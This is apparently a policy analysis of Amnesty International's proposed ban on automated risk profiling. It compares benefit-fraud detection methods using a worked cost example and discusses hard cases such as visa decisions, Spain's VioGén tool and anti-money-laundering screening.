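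Suppose an agency pays a rent allowance to 50,000 tenants and overpays 4,000 of them. In 2,500 cases, it has the wrong figure for the tenant's wages. In the other 1,500, it does not know that another adult has moved in. A full check costs £100 and always finds the problem. The agency has a risk model that costs £100,000 a year to maintain, and checks on the tenants it selects find overpayments three times as often as random checks.

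The agency could also compare the wages that tenants declare with those that employers report. This would find 2,250 of the 2,500 wrong figures but also flag 750 correct ones, for instance because an employer reported late. Writing to all 3,000 flagged tenants would cost £15 each, and the data link would cost £100,000.

| Method | Overpayments found | Contacts with correctly paid tenants | Cost |
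|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 checks chosen by the score | 1,200 | 3,800 | £600,000 |
| 5,000 random checks | 400 | 4,600 | £500,000 |
| Matching wages | 2,250 | 750 | £145,000 |
| Matching wages, then 5,000 random checks | 2,425 | 5,575 | £645,000 |
| Matching wages, then 5,000 checks chosen by the score | 2,775 | 5,225 | £745,000 |

If random checks were the only alternative, the agency would find 800 fewer overpayments without the score. If it matched wages first, it would find only 350 fewer, because the matching would already have caught most of the mistakes that the score could have found. After matching, each additional overpayment costs more than £1,100 to find with the score and nearly £2,900 with random checks. If the average overpayment is £1,000, neither set of checks pays for itself, except perhaps through deterrence.

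Matching does well here because the example assumes that most mistakes concern wages and that employers' reports are reliable. If all 4,000 overpayments came from unreported partners and lodgers, matching wages would find none of them. It also misses undeclared cash and reveals little about self-employment, so the agency would check employees more closely than people whose income employers don't report. The agency must also process wage data on every tenant, including the great majority who have made no mistake.

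Accurate records can produce unfair results even when no one uses them to make predictions. In Britain, the government calculates Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, each month from the wages employers report to the tax authority. Some employers pay early when payday falls on a weekend, so claimants could appear to have two months' wages in one month and none in the next, which cut some people's benefits. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of four single mothers whose wages had been reported correctly, holding that the government had acted irrationally by not providing for this problem. An agency that replaces a risk score with matching therefore has to let people explain a discrepancy before it takes money away.

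Random checks are a poor way to find individual wrong payments but a good way to estimate how many there are. Suppose the agency has matched wages and then checks 1,000 tenants at random, at a cost of £100,000. If it finds 35 overpayments, it can estimate that it is still overpaying between 1,200 and 2,300 tenants. It could repeat the checks a few years later to see whether a reform had worked. The other 965 tenants would have been checked mainly for the statistics, which is easier to defend if the check is a short letter rather than a home visit.

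Amnesty asks for "well-designed" random sampling but does not explain how far an agency may vary the chance of being checked. For example, an agency could check 5 per cent of payments above £1,000 and 1 per cent of smaller ones because mistakes in large payments cost more. This would not estimate anyone's likelihood of breaking a rule, so it seems to fall outside Amnesty's definition of risk profiling. But large families and disabled people often receive larger payments, so the agency would check them more often.

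Simpler rules prevent mistakes, so nobody has to look for them. The agency could fix each tenant's allowance for six months, even if their wages change. If this prevented 1,500 of the 2,500 mistakes about wages, it would achieve more than the score. But if 5,000 tenants got a pay rise and kept an average of £200 each that they would otherwise have lost, the change would cost £1 million. Tenants whose wages fell would also need a way to ask for a higher allowance straight away.

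Since 2024, US states have generally had to keep eligible children on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, for 12 months even if their parents' income rises. This means states insure some children whose families no longer meet the income limit, but fewer children lose their insurance over paperwork.

Simplification works best against honest mistakes. It does little to stop a claimant from inventing a tenancy, and fixed periods give people a reason to apply just before a pay rise. Amnesty also recommends help desks and plain-language guidance, which have similar limits. For deliberate fraud, it recommends investigating only when there is concrete evidence about an individual. Much of that evidence would come from mismatched records or tips, and an agency that relied more on tips would have to guard against malicious reports from neighbours and former partners.

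These replacements work much better for benefits than for policing or migration. Police can't search homes at random, and no database shows that someone will commit a burglary next month. Without profiling, police would have to rely more on reports from victims, ordinary investigation and patrols that aren't based on forecasts.

Visas are an even harder case, because EU law requires officials to predict what applicants will do. Under the Visa Code, they have to consider whether an applicant poses a risk of illegal immigration and intends to leave before the visa expires. They can check whether a bank statement is genuine or whether the applicant has overstayed before, but they still have to judge whether a first-time applicant with genuine papers will leave on time. Amnesty's ban would remove the software but not this duty, so EU lawmakers would also have to change the Visa Code if they wanted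 officials to stop predicting.

### Tools that protect people and other hard cases

Some police tools estimate who is in danger. Spain's VioGén, for example, assesses the risk to women who have reported abuse. The European Commission classifies tools that assess the risk to victims of domestic violence as high-risk but does not ban them. It says they can prevent harm but can also leave victims vulnerable if they are flawed.

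On balance, Amnesty's ban seems to include VioGén. It covers any police assessment of the likelihood of reoffending, with no exception for tools that estimate whether a man will attack his former partner again. Its definition does exclude cases where police already suspect a particular person of a crime, as they usually do after a woman reports a man. But that exclusion doesn't clearly apply to VioGén, because the score estimates the man's future behavior rather than whether he committed the reported crime.

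The usual argument against risk profiling is weaker here because the woman has asked the police for help and a high score brings her more protection. The main danger is a score that is too low. Police would still have to decide which women to protect first, so a ban would help only if officers made better decisions without the software.

Lawmakers could exempt tools that police use only to decide how to protect someone who has reported a threat. They could forbid police to use a tool's score to detain or punish the suspect, or to reduce protection because the score is low. Officers might still check on the suspect more often, but they would do so because of a specific complaint. Such an exemption would be hard to reconcile with Amnesty's claim that predicting an individual's crimes can never work. It would also have to be narrow, because a police force could describe almost any prediction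 of violence as a way to protect victims.

Because the ban covers only automated profiling, another difficulty is deciding where automation begins. The ban would apply to an officer who enters answers in a program, but seemingly not to one who uses the same answers to add up points on a paper form. Crime maps raise a similar question. A map of last month's burglaries only describes the past, but a commander who sends patrols to the streets shaded darkest is making a forecast. The ban might apply if software shades those streets automatically.

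Tax audits are not social security and are usually not police work, so under a ban limited to the three fields, a government could apparently continue to profile taxpayers after it stopped profiling benefit claimants. That might correct an imbalance, since Amnesty complains that privileged people largely escape this kind of surveillance. But in some countries the tax authority also pays benefits, and it would have to keep the data it uses to profile taxpayers from being used to profile claimants.

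Private profiling can become law enforcement, as it does in banking. A bank looks for stolen cards to protect its own business, but it screens customers for money laundering because the law requires it to help the state find criminals. The European Commission says that the EU's ban on crime prediction can apply to such screening, but not when banks follow the anti-money-laundering rules, including those on human review. Amnesty mentions fraud detection in the financial sector as a field for safeguards, but does not say whether screening for the state belongs in the same category.

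The safeguards Amnesty proposes outside the three fields are stricter than most existing law. Organisations would have to commission independent assessments of a system's effects on human rights before and after introducing it, paying particular attention to people on low incomes, racialised groups and refugees. They would have to list the system in a public register, tell people when it processes their data, and disclose the information needed to judge its effects, including source code where applicable. Affected communities would take part in the system's development, and public interest organisations could go to court without waiting for an individual victim to come forward.

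Amnesty would also reverse the burden of proof. An organisation that could not show that its system was compatible with human rights would have to stop using it, and could resume only if it could guarantee non-discrimination. If "guarantee" means that no group may face more checks than another, hardly any profiling system could pass, and the safeguards would amount to a ban. If it means that the organisation must justify any difference with good evidence, some systems might pass, and Amnesty would have to explain why a benefits agency with equally good evidence should not be able to justify its system in the same way.
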